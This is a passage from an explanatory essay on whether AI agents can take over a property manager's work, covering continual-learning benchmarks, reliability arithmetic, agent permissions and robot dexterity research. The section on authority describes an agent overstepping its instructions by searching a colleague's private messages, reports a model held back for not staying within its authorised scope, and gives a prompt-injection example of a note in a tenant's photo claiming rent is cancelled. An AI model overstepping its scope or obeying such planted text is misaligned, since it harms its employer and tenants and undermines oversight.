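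The agent also needs a reason to search. The property manager remembers last winter's bill as soon as she hears the plumber's name. Software could handle this case by looking up every name before every call. Choosing what to search for is harder when nothing in the new message points to the old one. When a tenant complains of a musty smell, the manager remembers that the washing machine in the flat above leaked in March. The agent would find the leak only if it searched for the neighbours' repairs.

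### Changing the model itself

Developers can also change a model's weights by training it on what happened at work. But the new training can overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer explains that a neural network spreads its knowledge across all its weights, so adjusting them for a new task disrupts how they handled earlier ones. An agent trained on the agency's repair requests might become worse at reading leases.

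IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes several ways to limit the damage. Developers can mix old material into the new training, add fresh capacity for new skills, or protect the weights that matter most. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, does the last of these by minimising

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

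Here *L*<sub>new</sub> is the error on the new task, θ* are the old weights, and *F*<sub>*i*</sub> estimates how much the old skills depend on weight *i*. Changing an important weight adds a large penalty, so training mostly adjusts the others. Raising λ reduces forgetting, but if it is too high the model hardly learns the new task.

In 2025 Google proposed Nested Learning, in which some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly. Its prototype did better than a standard transformer on several language tests, but Gabe Goodhart, who works on AI at IBM, said the results did not solve the problem of forgetting. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, according to the publication Transformer.

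Even with a perfect learning method, each employer would probably need its own version of the model. One set of weights normally serves thousands of customers, so a model that learned from one agency's tenants might reveal something about them to another agency.

### What experience adds in experiments

An agent that does well on its fiftieth task may have learned from the first 49, or it may have been good from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separated the two by running each agent twice, once with its memory of earlier tasks and once starting afresh every time. They measured

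$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{memory}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where *r* is the average score and *r*<sub>max</sub> the highest possible one. A gain of 100% would mean that experience made the agent perfect.

In one of the six kinds of work, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has cryptic names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers these details needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

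| How the agent remembers | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| The developer's coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notepad that the model updates | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored facts | | 20.2% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | | 8.6% |

The best agent therefore captured about a quarter of the possible improvement. It clearly learned from experience in sales forecasting and monitoring radio channels, but hardly at all in poker, programming in an unfamiliar codebase or comparing studies of diseases. Agents often kept an early mistaken belief even after feedback showed it was wrong. Poor vision can't explain these failures, since the agents received even the radio scans as lists of frequencies. However, the maximum score is theoretical, and a person might not reach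 it either.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported better results. It gave agents sequences of 100 related tasks in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. With feedback after each task, agents did better in sequence than when they started each task afresh in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. It also tested whether two of the models did better when they wrote and revised files of reusable instructions. Averaged over three fields, these two models scored 0.47 out of 1 when they started afresh, and 0.57 both when they kept earlier context and feedback and when they maintained the files.

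Some of the improvement may have come from learning how answers had to be written to be marked correct. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on healthcare questions that required an exact match, which would be a very large rise if the agent had mainly lacked medical knowledge. This kind of learning is still useful, since new employees also spend their first weeks finding out how their boss likes things done.

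The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on something closer to a simulated job. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five connected assignments, and an agent has to pass one to get the next. In one task, the agent acts as an engineer at a company that uses an old processor design. It has to work out which later bug fixes affect the company's chips, measure a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the old design, prepare the security approval, and write notices for customers using its earlier results. The simulated email and other programs keep their records from one assignment to the next.

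With one chance to revise failed work, the best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 28 of the 120 tasks. The median agent passed the first assignment in 62.5% of tasks and all five in 8.3%. Most of this drop would occur even if an agent learned nothing and its chance of passing stayed at 62.5% for every assignment, since it would then finish 9.5% of the tasks (0.625⁵). The drop therefore doesn't by itself show an inability to learn. Later assignments also have longer checklists, while the agents that reach them tend to be on easier tasks. Measuring what the agents' memory contributes would require resetting it between tasks, as the paper acknowledges.

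The software around the model made a large difference. The same six models passed an average of 28% of assignments in an agent program called Hermes and 17% in another called OpenClaw. After a failed attempt, feedback that named only the general area of the mistake raised the pass rate by 5.3 percentage points for the median agent and 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.

All these agents had fixed weights and many still improved, which supports the view that notes and long context are enough. Copying an agent's notes would also give fifty others its experience at once, which no employer can do with staff. Reynolds objects that models use large context windows and searchable files to "fake persistence", because without them the model has learned nothing. That matters for a theory of intelligence, but an employer has little reason to care where the memory is stored, and the manager would also struggle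 without her diary.

The argument is weakest when the history is long. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, keeping the whole history worked about as well as every other method or better, but the tests covered tens of tasks and were mostly text. A year of calls and screen recordings would be too long to keep in full, so the agent would have to rely on notes and searches, which were no better in these tests and often worse.

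### A hundred steps without a serious mistake

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will probably fail somewhere in a hundred steps, whereas at 99.9% it will probably succeed:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37, \qquad 0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

The checklists in the *Continual Learning Exam* show how demanding this is. An assignment has about 27 items on average, and the agent fails if it misses one. Passing 62.5% of such assignments takes about 98.3% reliability per item. To finish a whole task of 134 items nine times out of ten, an agent would need 99.92%. (The grader was another model, which agreed with people on 96.9% of items, so it probably rejected some good work.)

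As with Karpathy's nines, these sums assume independent errors that nobody corrects. If the agent makes an error with probability *e* at each step and notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors, its chance of getting through *n* steps becomes

$$P = \big(1 - e(1-c)\big)^n$$

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps, with a 1% error rate |
|---|---|
| none | 37% |
| half | 61% |
| nine in ten | 90% |

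Catching and fixing nine errors in ten helps as much as making a tenth as many. People rely on correction all the time, since hardly anyone types a hundred lines without a mistake. But an agent can only correct mistakes that are still reversible, such as a wrong figure in a draft, and not an eviction notice that the tenant has already read.

If mistakes aren't independent, an agent could do better or worse than these estimates. If its mistakes come in clusters, an average of 99% per step might mean that 99 out of 100 jobs are perfect and one is wrong at every step, which is much better than a 37% success rate. But an agent that misunderstands the instructions will probably misunderstand them again when it checks its work, so *c* is lowest for the mistakes that matter most.

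METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete half the time. According to Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, this was about an hour for the best model then, but only about 15 minutes if the agent had to succeed 80% of the time. A constant risk of failure per minute would predict 19 minutes, so that assumption was roughly right for these tasks, which mostly involved software. For 99% reliability, Epoch AI extrapolated to less than a minute. By May 2026, METR's 50% figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The same ratio between the 50% and 99% figures would give about ten minutes at 99%, but data at such high success rates are too sparse for this estimate to be reliable.

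METR's human testers also failed to complete about half of the hour-long tasks, partly because the way METR paid them encouraged them to give up early. Outside METR's tests, task length isn't a reliable guide to how well agents do, since agents on the Remote Labor Index did no worse on longer projects.

### Authority to act

The property manager can log in to the agency's bank account, approve repairs up to a set amount and sign letters in the agency's name. The agency could give an AI agent the same logins in an afternoon. These permissions are easy to limit, because the bank can refuse any payment above £200 no matter what the AI agent tries.

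Instructions are harder to enforce because they never cover everything the software allows. An agent told to find a tenant's new address, with access to the agency's email, might search a colleague's private messages for it. Nothing would stop the agent, and it might even find the address, but a good employee would know that she wasn't meant to look there.

Even the most capable models can perceive their instructions perfectly and still go beyond them. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI evidently considered the problem serious enough to hold back a model that was otherwise nearly ready. By November, outside testers were working with a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

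More senses can make control harder, because each kind of input gives outsiders another way to instruct the agent. A tenant could send a photograph of a damp wall with a note taped to it saying that the owner has cancelled this month's rent. A text-only agent couldn't see the note, but an agent that can read it has to distinguish it from an instruction from its employer.

The agency can have a person approve the agent's actions, but then it is still paying for part of the job. Suppose a check takes 50p of somebody's time and catches every mistake. If the agent is right with probability *p* and a wrong payment costs *L* pounds, the agency saves money by skipping the check only if

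$$(1-p)\,L < 0.50$$

An error rate of up to 2.5% is acceptable for a £20 refund, but the rate must be below 0.01% for a £5,000 roofing bill. An agent could therefore take over small payments long before large ones, as a junior employee does.

Employers also trust employees partly because employees can be punished for misconduct. A manager who steals a deposit can lose her job and her reputation, and may go to prison. A model has nothing comparable to lose. This may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because employers already pay for many of their employees' mistakes. A developer or an insurer could agree to pay for a model's mistakes, but would want to know how often it makes them.

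They could learn how often the agent makes mistakes from its record, but only slowly. After *n* payments without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the agent is safe enough to pay the roofer unchecked would take about 30,000 faultless payments. A small agency will never make that many, but a developer could pool the records of all its customers.

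The pooled record is useful only if every agency uses the same model and that model doesn't change, which conflicts with learning on the job. Goodhart told IBM that "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust", since what worked yesterday should work today. If each agency's agent kept changing its weights, the 30,000 payments would have been made by many different models, and the one about to pay the roofer might have made only a few. Notes weaken the record less, because the agency can read them and delete a bad one, but a new note can also change how the agent handles the next bill.

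## Whether added senses let a model do physical work

An agent that the agency trusts to pay the roofer still can't mend the roof. A drone's camera could show it the missing tiles, and robot arms could in principle replace them, but the agent would have to know how to move the arms, and people have written down very little of that knowledge.

A plumber tightening a nut under a sink judges its tightness mostly by the resistance she feels in her spanner, because a nut that is tight enough looks the same as one that is about to crack. She also has to react quickly. People tighten their grip on a slipping object within about a tenth of a second, before they have time to think. An agent doing office work can spend forty minutes on a form and undo a wrong click, but a robot that nudges a glass too hard has to deal with a tipping glass, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

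Robots also have worse hands than people do. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay by Rodney Brooks, points out that the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks has built robots for decades, and his companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the factory robot Baxter. He writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

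### From camera images to motor commands

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, presented in April. The model works in five steps.

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply pictures of the present moment and of the last few seconds. An encoder turns them into tokens and compresses the earlier pictures so that they take up no extra room.
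2. Gemma 3, a small open model from Google that can take images, processes these tokens together with the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. It has about 4 billion parameters.
3. A network of 860 million parameters, called the action expert, uses Gemma's internal results to produce the next 50 motor commands at once. It starts from random numbers and corrects them in five passes until they form a movement.
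4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these commands while the model prepares the next batch.
5. A simple controller drives each joint towards the position in the latest command.

Training aims, approximately, at

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\big]$$

Here *o* stands for the recent observations, *C* for the instruction and anything else in the prompt, and *a* for the batch of *H* movements that came next in the recording. Training adjusts the model's numbers θ to make those movements as probable as possible.

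Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a batch of 50 commands covers one second. The model makes a new plan every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The parts that deal with meaning can run more slowly. One network breaks "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and it makes a new picture when the step changes or after four seconds.

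If a glass starts to slip just after the cameras take a picture, the robot may follow its old plan for another half second. The next plan can take up to 0.24 seconds to arrive, the longest delay the researchers trained the model to handle. A glass falls from a kitchen worktop to the floor in less than half a second, so a robot like this has to grip things in a way that makes them unlikely to slip.

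### What the language model contributes

π0.7 can use what Gemma learned from text and pictures. Ai and colleagues asked robots to pick up "the object I would use to eat soup" or the fruit on the largest plate, and π0.7 did much better at this than the company's earlier models. Although robots in the training recordings always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tray, π0.7 could do the reverse when asked. Taking food from the microwave back to the fridge required the generated pictures as well as an instruction.

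The model had to learn movement from other data: recordings of people operating robots by remote control, the robots' own attempts, and first-person video of people at work. The researchers also trained Gemma, the language model, to predict movements in a coarser form. But they blocked the action expert's training from changing Gemma's weights, which keeps Gemma's training more stable.

An experiment with an air fryer shows that language can extend these skills. The robot failed when it was simply asked to cook a sweet potato, but it could do it when a person talked it through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained the planning network on those spoken instructions, without recording any new movements, and the robot did about as well alone as it had with coaching.

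The task may not have been very new, though. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the training data included video of another robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data, they can't be certain which tasks the model has never seen.

π0.7 is close to a literal test of the extension claim, since it is a language model with cameras and motor commands added. Gemma's knowledge was useful from the start, but adding outputs did not by itself give it any skill at using them. Whether a model of this kind can do a job depends largely on whether developers can get enough data about movement.

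### A hundred thousand years of robot data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks this will take a long time. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, compares the data behind language models with the data available for robots. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view what a large vision-language model trains on. At 240 words a minute without a break, that comes to

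$$100{,}000 \times 525{,}600 \times 240 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{13} \text{ words}$$

or about 16 trillion tokens, which is a realistic size for a training set. Robots need video combined with motor commands, and the largest such collection that people had made by remote control held about one year of it. A team that collects one year of data per year would need 100,000 years to catch up.

The size of the gap depends on how many robots are working. If *N* robots each record *h* hours a day, collecting 100,000 years of data takes

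$$T = \frac{100{,}000}{N\,h/24} \text{ years}$$

Collecting this much data would take 10,000 robots 30 years at eight hours a day, and 100,000 robots three years. But nobody will buy 100,000 robots that can't do useful work, so the data has to come from somewhere else first.

Goldberg says another source, simulation, works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips but is unreliable for handling objects. Tiny differences in friction and in how materials bend decide whether a grip holds, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Online video shows plenty of hands at work, but software can't recover exact finger movements from a flat picture. He estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video, while Epoch AI's figures imply over 250,000. The difference hardly affects his objection, which is about precision.

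Goldberg proposes starting with robots that do one useful job, and combining learning with conventional engineering to make them reliable enough to sell. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, makes parcel-sorting machines that together sorted over 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data in four years. That is roughly 520 parcels an hour for each machine. Goldberg says the machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, so they succeed more than 99% of the time. However, a robot can learn little about taps from parcel-sorting data.

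According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia expect humanoid robots to perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years. Goldberg expects data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, and disagrees mainly about when.

The comparison with language models may also overstate how much data robot models need. A robot model that starts from Gemma already has Gemma's general knowledge, such as what a fridge is, so it needs data only for what Gemma lacks. Hours are also a crude measure of data. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of their robot data, π0.7 did much worse on new tasks, while removing a random 20% hurt performance far less. They also found that adding slow and clumsy recordings of laundry folding could make a model worse, but that more data kept helping when labels in the training data marked how good each recording was.

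### Touch

Brooks instead objects that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. He says Tesla and Figure, which both make humanoid robots, plan to teach their robots mainly from video of people using their hands. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do tasks like folding T-shirts.

He accepts that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text, but argues that engineers in those fields could build on technology that already captured what a human needs. For example, telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener relies on, and writing had turned language into symbols. People have no comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back to someone else. A video shows where the fingers go but leaves out how hard they press and what they feel.

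To show how much touch matters, he describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, fails to pick up a dropped match and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

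The films also show that she could still light the match. She had her sight, the sense of force in her muscles and a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. A robot that is four times slower than a person could still be worth using overnight in a warehouse, but not on a job that must be finished before glue sets.

Unlike most critics of the extension claim, Brooks thinks a missing sense is the obstacle. If he is right, the weak version is correct for manual work, and touch is one of the necessary senses. But developers can't add touch the way they added images, because there is no internet-scale collection of touch recordings. Researchers at MIT have begun to collect some with a robot hand fixed to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers, and sensors in the fingers record each contact.

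Some evidence suggests that robots can manage without touch for longer than Brooks expects. His essay cites challenges set by his colleague Benjie Holson, all of which an eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported solving a series of such tasks by training its latest model further on them. π0.7 later matched specialised models on several, including turning a shirt inside out and making a peanut butter sandwich, without separate training for each. Its robots have two-finger grippers, and the model receives images and joint positions but no touch signals.

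Holson had already explained why laundry suits such robots. A camera can show whether the gripper is holding the cloth, folding takes little force, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Plumbing tasks such as screwing on a tap require greater precision.

### What robots learn from film of human hands

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) directly tested whether video of people improves a robot's dexterity. The team, mostly at Nvidia, collected 20,854 hours of video, nearly all from cameras that people wore on their heads in homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. This labelled the video with actions, as the inverse dynamics model did for the Minecraft videos.

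The researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of the film, then gave each model remote-controlled demonstrations of five tasks on the real robot: rolling up a shirt, sorting cards, picking up fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps, and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. Each task had 100 demonstrations, except rolling up a shirt, which had 20. The average score for completing the tasks rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of film to 0.71 with 20,000.

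The error *L* in predicting human hand movements fell just as steadily:

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003\,\ln D$$

Zheng and colleagues define *D* as hours of film, but the formula would then give a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. *D* is presumably in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 to 0.015.

Each doubling of the amount of film added about 0.095 to the robot's score. If that continued, three more doublings, to about 160,000 hours, would bring the score close to 1. A little over a hundred people wearing cameras could record that much in a working year. The gains will probably shrink, because the last failures tend to be the hardest to remove, but 160,000 hours is only 18 years, far less than Goldberg's 100,000 years.

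However, the five tasks were all done at a table, and the score includes partial credit. A robot that picks up the syringe and draws liquid but never injects it gets 0.4. The robot also still needed robot demonstrations. In another experiment, it first trained on some practice data that matched human and robot movements. One robot demonstration and 100 human ones then gave it 88% success at folding a shirt, but only 55% at unscrewing water bottles. When it failed with the bottles, it often lost its grip after the cap came off, a mistake that touch might prevent.

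*IronMind* (2026) found a similar trend with up to 10,000 hours of human video and robot data, though the trend was in prediction error, not in success on a robot. The argument for using more human video is that it costs so little to record. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) used ordinary single-camera recordings of daily life, and suggests that anyone who films their day could become "a robot teacher". It also expects that robots will still need a modest amount of their own data afterwards.

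### Learning on the job

Working robots already provide some of that data. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two customers that used its earlier model π0.6. One, Weave, has robots folding laundry in San Francisco. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's general training, interventions by remote staff fell by half and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%. The other, Ultra, has robots packing online orders in warehouses, and adding its recordings made them faster.

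A robot can also learn from its own attempts, as the Minecraft agent did. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pick a carrot off a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. After two rounds of practice, its successes rose from 32 to 42 out of 50, and from 8 to 17 out of 25 when conditions differed from those in training. Real-world practice is slow because someone has to put the carrot back after each attempt.

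These results support Goldberg's plan of starting with narrow jobs, but the machines that collect the data don't have to be as specialised as his parcel sorters. Epoch AI describes early evidence that adapting a general robot model now works better than training one from scratch for a single task. The Toyota Research Institute compared the two approaches in 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, and the adapted general model did at least as well on nearly all tasks.

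### Success rates in unfamiliar places

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) showed an autonomous wheel loader filling a dump truck in Utah and a robot smoothing metal parts for its own assembly. The second robot's makers had first spent four days adapting the model. The range of tasks is impressive, but the announcement gives no success rates, so the films show that the robots can do these tasks but not how often they succeed.

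Even measured trials are often small. *RoboArena* (2025) describes a typical evaluation as 17 tasks with 44 attempts in all. If a robot succeeds at 80% of 44 attempts, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. To improve on this, RoboArena has evaluators compare two models at a time in a wider variety of real settings.

Three other tests measure how robots cope with change. *WLA³* (2026) compares a new model with Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 on six real tasks, after moving the objects or changing the lighting or background. Both models had trained on the same demonstrations. *X2Real* (2026) runs four general robot models through tabletop tasks in simulation, under familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and includes wall-oss-preview, a model by the benchmark's own creators. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*, from Stanford, ranks outside teams on simulated household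 chores.

| Model and conditions | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7, tasks it trained on | real robots | often over 90% |
| π0.7, new tasks or a new robot for the task | real robots | 60–80% |
| WLA³, changed surroundings | real robot | 82% |
| π0.5, changed surroundings | real robot | 66% |
| wall-oss-preview, familiar conditions | simulation | 54% |
| wall-oss-preview, unfamiliar conditions | simulation | 34% |
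| Best BEHAVIOR entry, whole chores | simulation | 12% |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking. Except in the last row, the figures come from developers testing their own models or, in the case of π0.5, a competitor's. Still, robots do clearly worse when something is new, and they often complete only part of a task. In *X2Real*, a model called DreamZero completed under 5% of tasks in familiar conditions but got about a third of the way through a task on average.

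Ai and colleagues also compared π0.7 with people, using a pair of heavy industrial arms for which they had no recordings of laundry folding. Ten experienced remote operators, folding a shirt with the arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7, which had never folded with those arms either, succeeded 80% of the time.

This comparison is the physical counterpart of Ruth in the chat window, since the person and the model had to work through the same robot. Nearly all of the operators could presumably fold a shirt reliably with their own hands, so the robot's arms, its grippers and their lack of touch must have caused much of the drop in performance. If so, a better model would solve only part of the problem. But the operators had no chance to practise, and they might have done much better than the model after an afternoon with the arms.

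### Speed and help from people

An employer also needs to know how fast a robot works and how often someone has to step in. Positronic, a robotics company, built a test called PhAIL that measures items per hour and time between failures on real hardware (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). *Introducing PhAIL* describes hundreds of runs for each of four vision-language-action models, which controlled an arm moving items from one tote to another. The operator didn't know which model was running.

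Smith's *PhAIL*, a short AI-generated news item based on a Reddit post, reports that the best model worked at 5% of human speed and needed help every four minutes. These figures need confirmation, and they would predate π0.7.

Ultra's result looks far better. Its robot packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. But the figure doesn't show how often they stepped in. They could have done so three times for nearly six minutes each, or a hundred times for ten seconds each, which would be about 13 times an hour, hardly less often than in Positronic's test. Neither Ultra nor Weave compares its robots' speed with a person's.

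A warehouse robot can still be profitable if it often needs brief human help. If a robot needs help 3.6% of the time, one remote worker could in theory look after 27 robots. In practice the number would be lower, because two robots will often need help at once, but the warehouse would still employ far fewer packers. This comes closer to replacing workers than anything a robot does in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it depends on people being on call and on a model that developers have adapted to one kind of work.

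Physical Intelligence describes the same routine for all its early customers: collect demonstrations, train, test, and use the failures to decide what to record next. Some customers had network problems because the model runs on remote servers. Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that the company had no revenue yet and was in talks that would value it at about $20 billion. The valuation suggests that investors expect a lot, but it isn't evidence of what the robots can do.

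Forecasts still differ widely. Scientific American quotes Huang, who called the gap "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, and Brooks, who wrote six months later that a profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Packing robots bolted to a workstation don't settle the disagreement, because Brooks's forecast was about humanoids.

### A camera, a voice and somebody else's hands

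A model can do some physical work without a robot by telling a person what to do. For example, a tenant can point her phone at the pipes under the sink, and the model can use the picture to talk her through the repair. This reverses the air-fryer experiment, in which a person coached a robot.

Ai and colleagues gave the robot pictures too, because "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle. The tenant doesn't need a picture, because she has opened doors since she was small. This suggests that spoken instructions should work well when a job consists of movements the person already knows in an order she doesn't, such as bleeding a radiator or resetting a tripped switch. They should work badly for plastering and other jobs that take manual skill, because a beginner with perfect instructions still makes a lumpy wall.

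Most skilled jobs contain both. The table gives a rough judgement of how far a beginner could get in replacing a kitchen tap by following spoken instructions.

| Part of the job | Could a voice guide a beginner through it? |
|---|---|
| Finding the source of the leak | yes, if the phone fits behind the sink |
| Choosing the right new tap | yes |
| Turning off the water and draining the pipe | yes |
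| Loosening a seized nut | partly |
| Tightening the new fitting | partly |
| Checking for leaks | yes |

The two difficult parts both depend on force. The beginner has all 17,000 touch receptors but doesn't know what a nut feels like just before it cracks. The model may have read descriptions of that feeling, but it can only learn what she feels from her words, and "it's quite stiff" doesn't tell it much. Timing is also a problem. A model that looks at one frame a second and takes another second to reply can say which way to turn the spanner, but it will say "stop" too late.

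A plumber on a video call would face most of the same limits. An agency could assign some repairs to a plumber who visits, some to a beginner guided by a plumber on a video call, and some to a beginner guided by a model. Comparing the first two groups would show how much it helps to have the plumber do the repair in person, and comparing the last two would show how far the model falls short of a plumber at guiding a beginner.

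Whether guidance saves money depends on how often guided workers make mistakes and how much those mistakes cost. Suppose a plumber charges £80 for an hour's work, and a handyman at £20 an hour needs two hours with a model's help. The agency saves £40 before paying for the model. If one guided repair in fifty causes £2,000 of water damage that the plumber would have avoided, the expected cost of £40 per repair cancels the saving. British law requires a registered engineer for work on gas boilers, so the agency can't use the handyman for those jobs.

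When a model gives guidance, somebody also has to do the work. The model replaces the plumber's knowledge, but the hours of labour stay the same or increase. But a model with a camera and a voice could take over a real part of the property manager's job, because she already handles most repairs by telling other people what to do.

A handyman who wears a camera while he follows the model's instructions would also be recording the kind of first-person video that Zheng and colleagues used. His recordings would include a spoken explanation of each step, which ordinary film of people at work usually lacks, but they wouldn't show how hard he pulled on the spanner.
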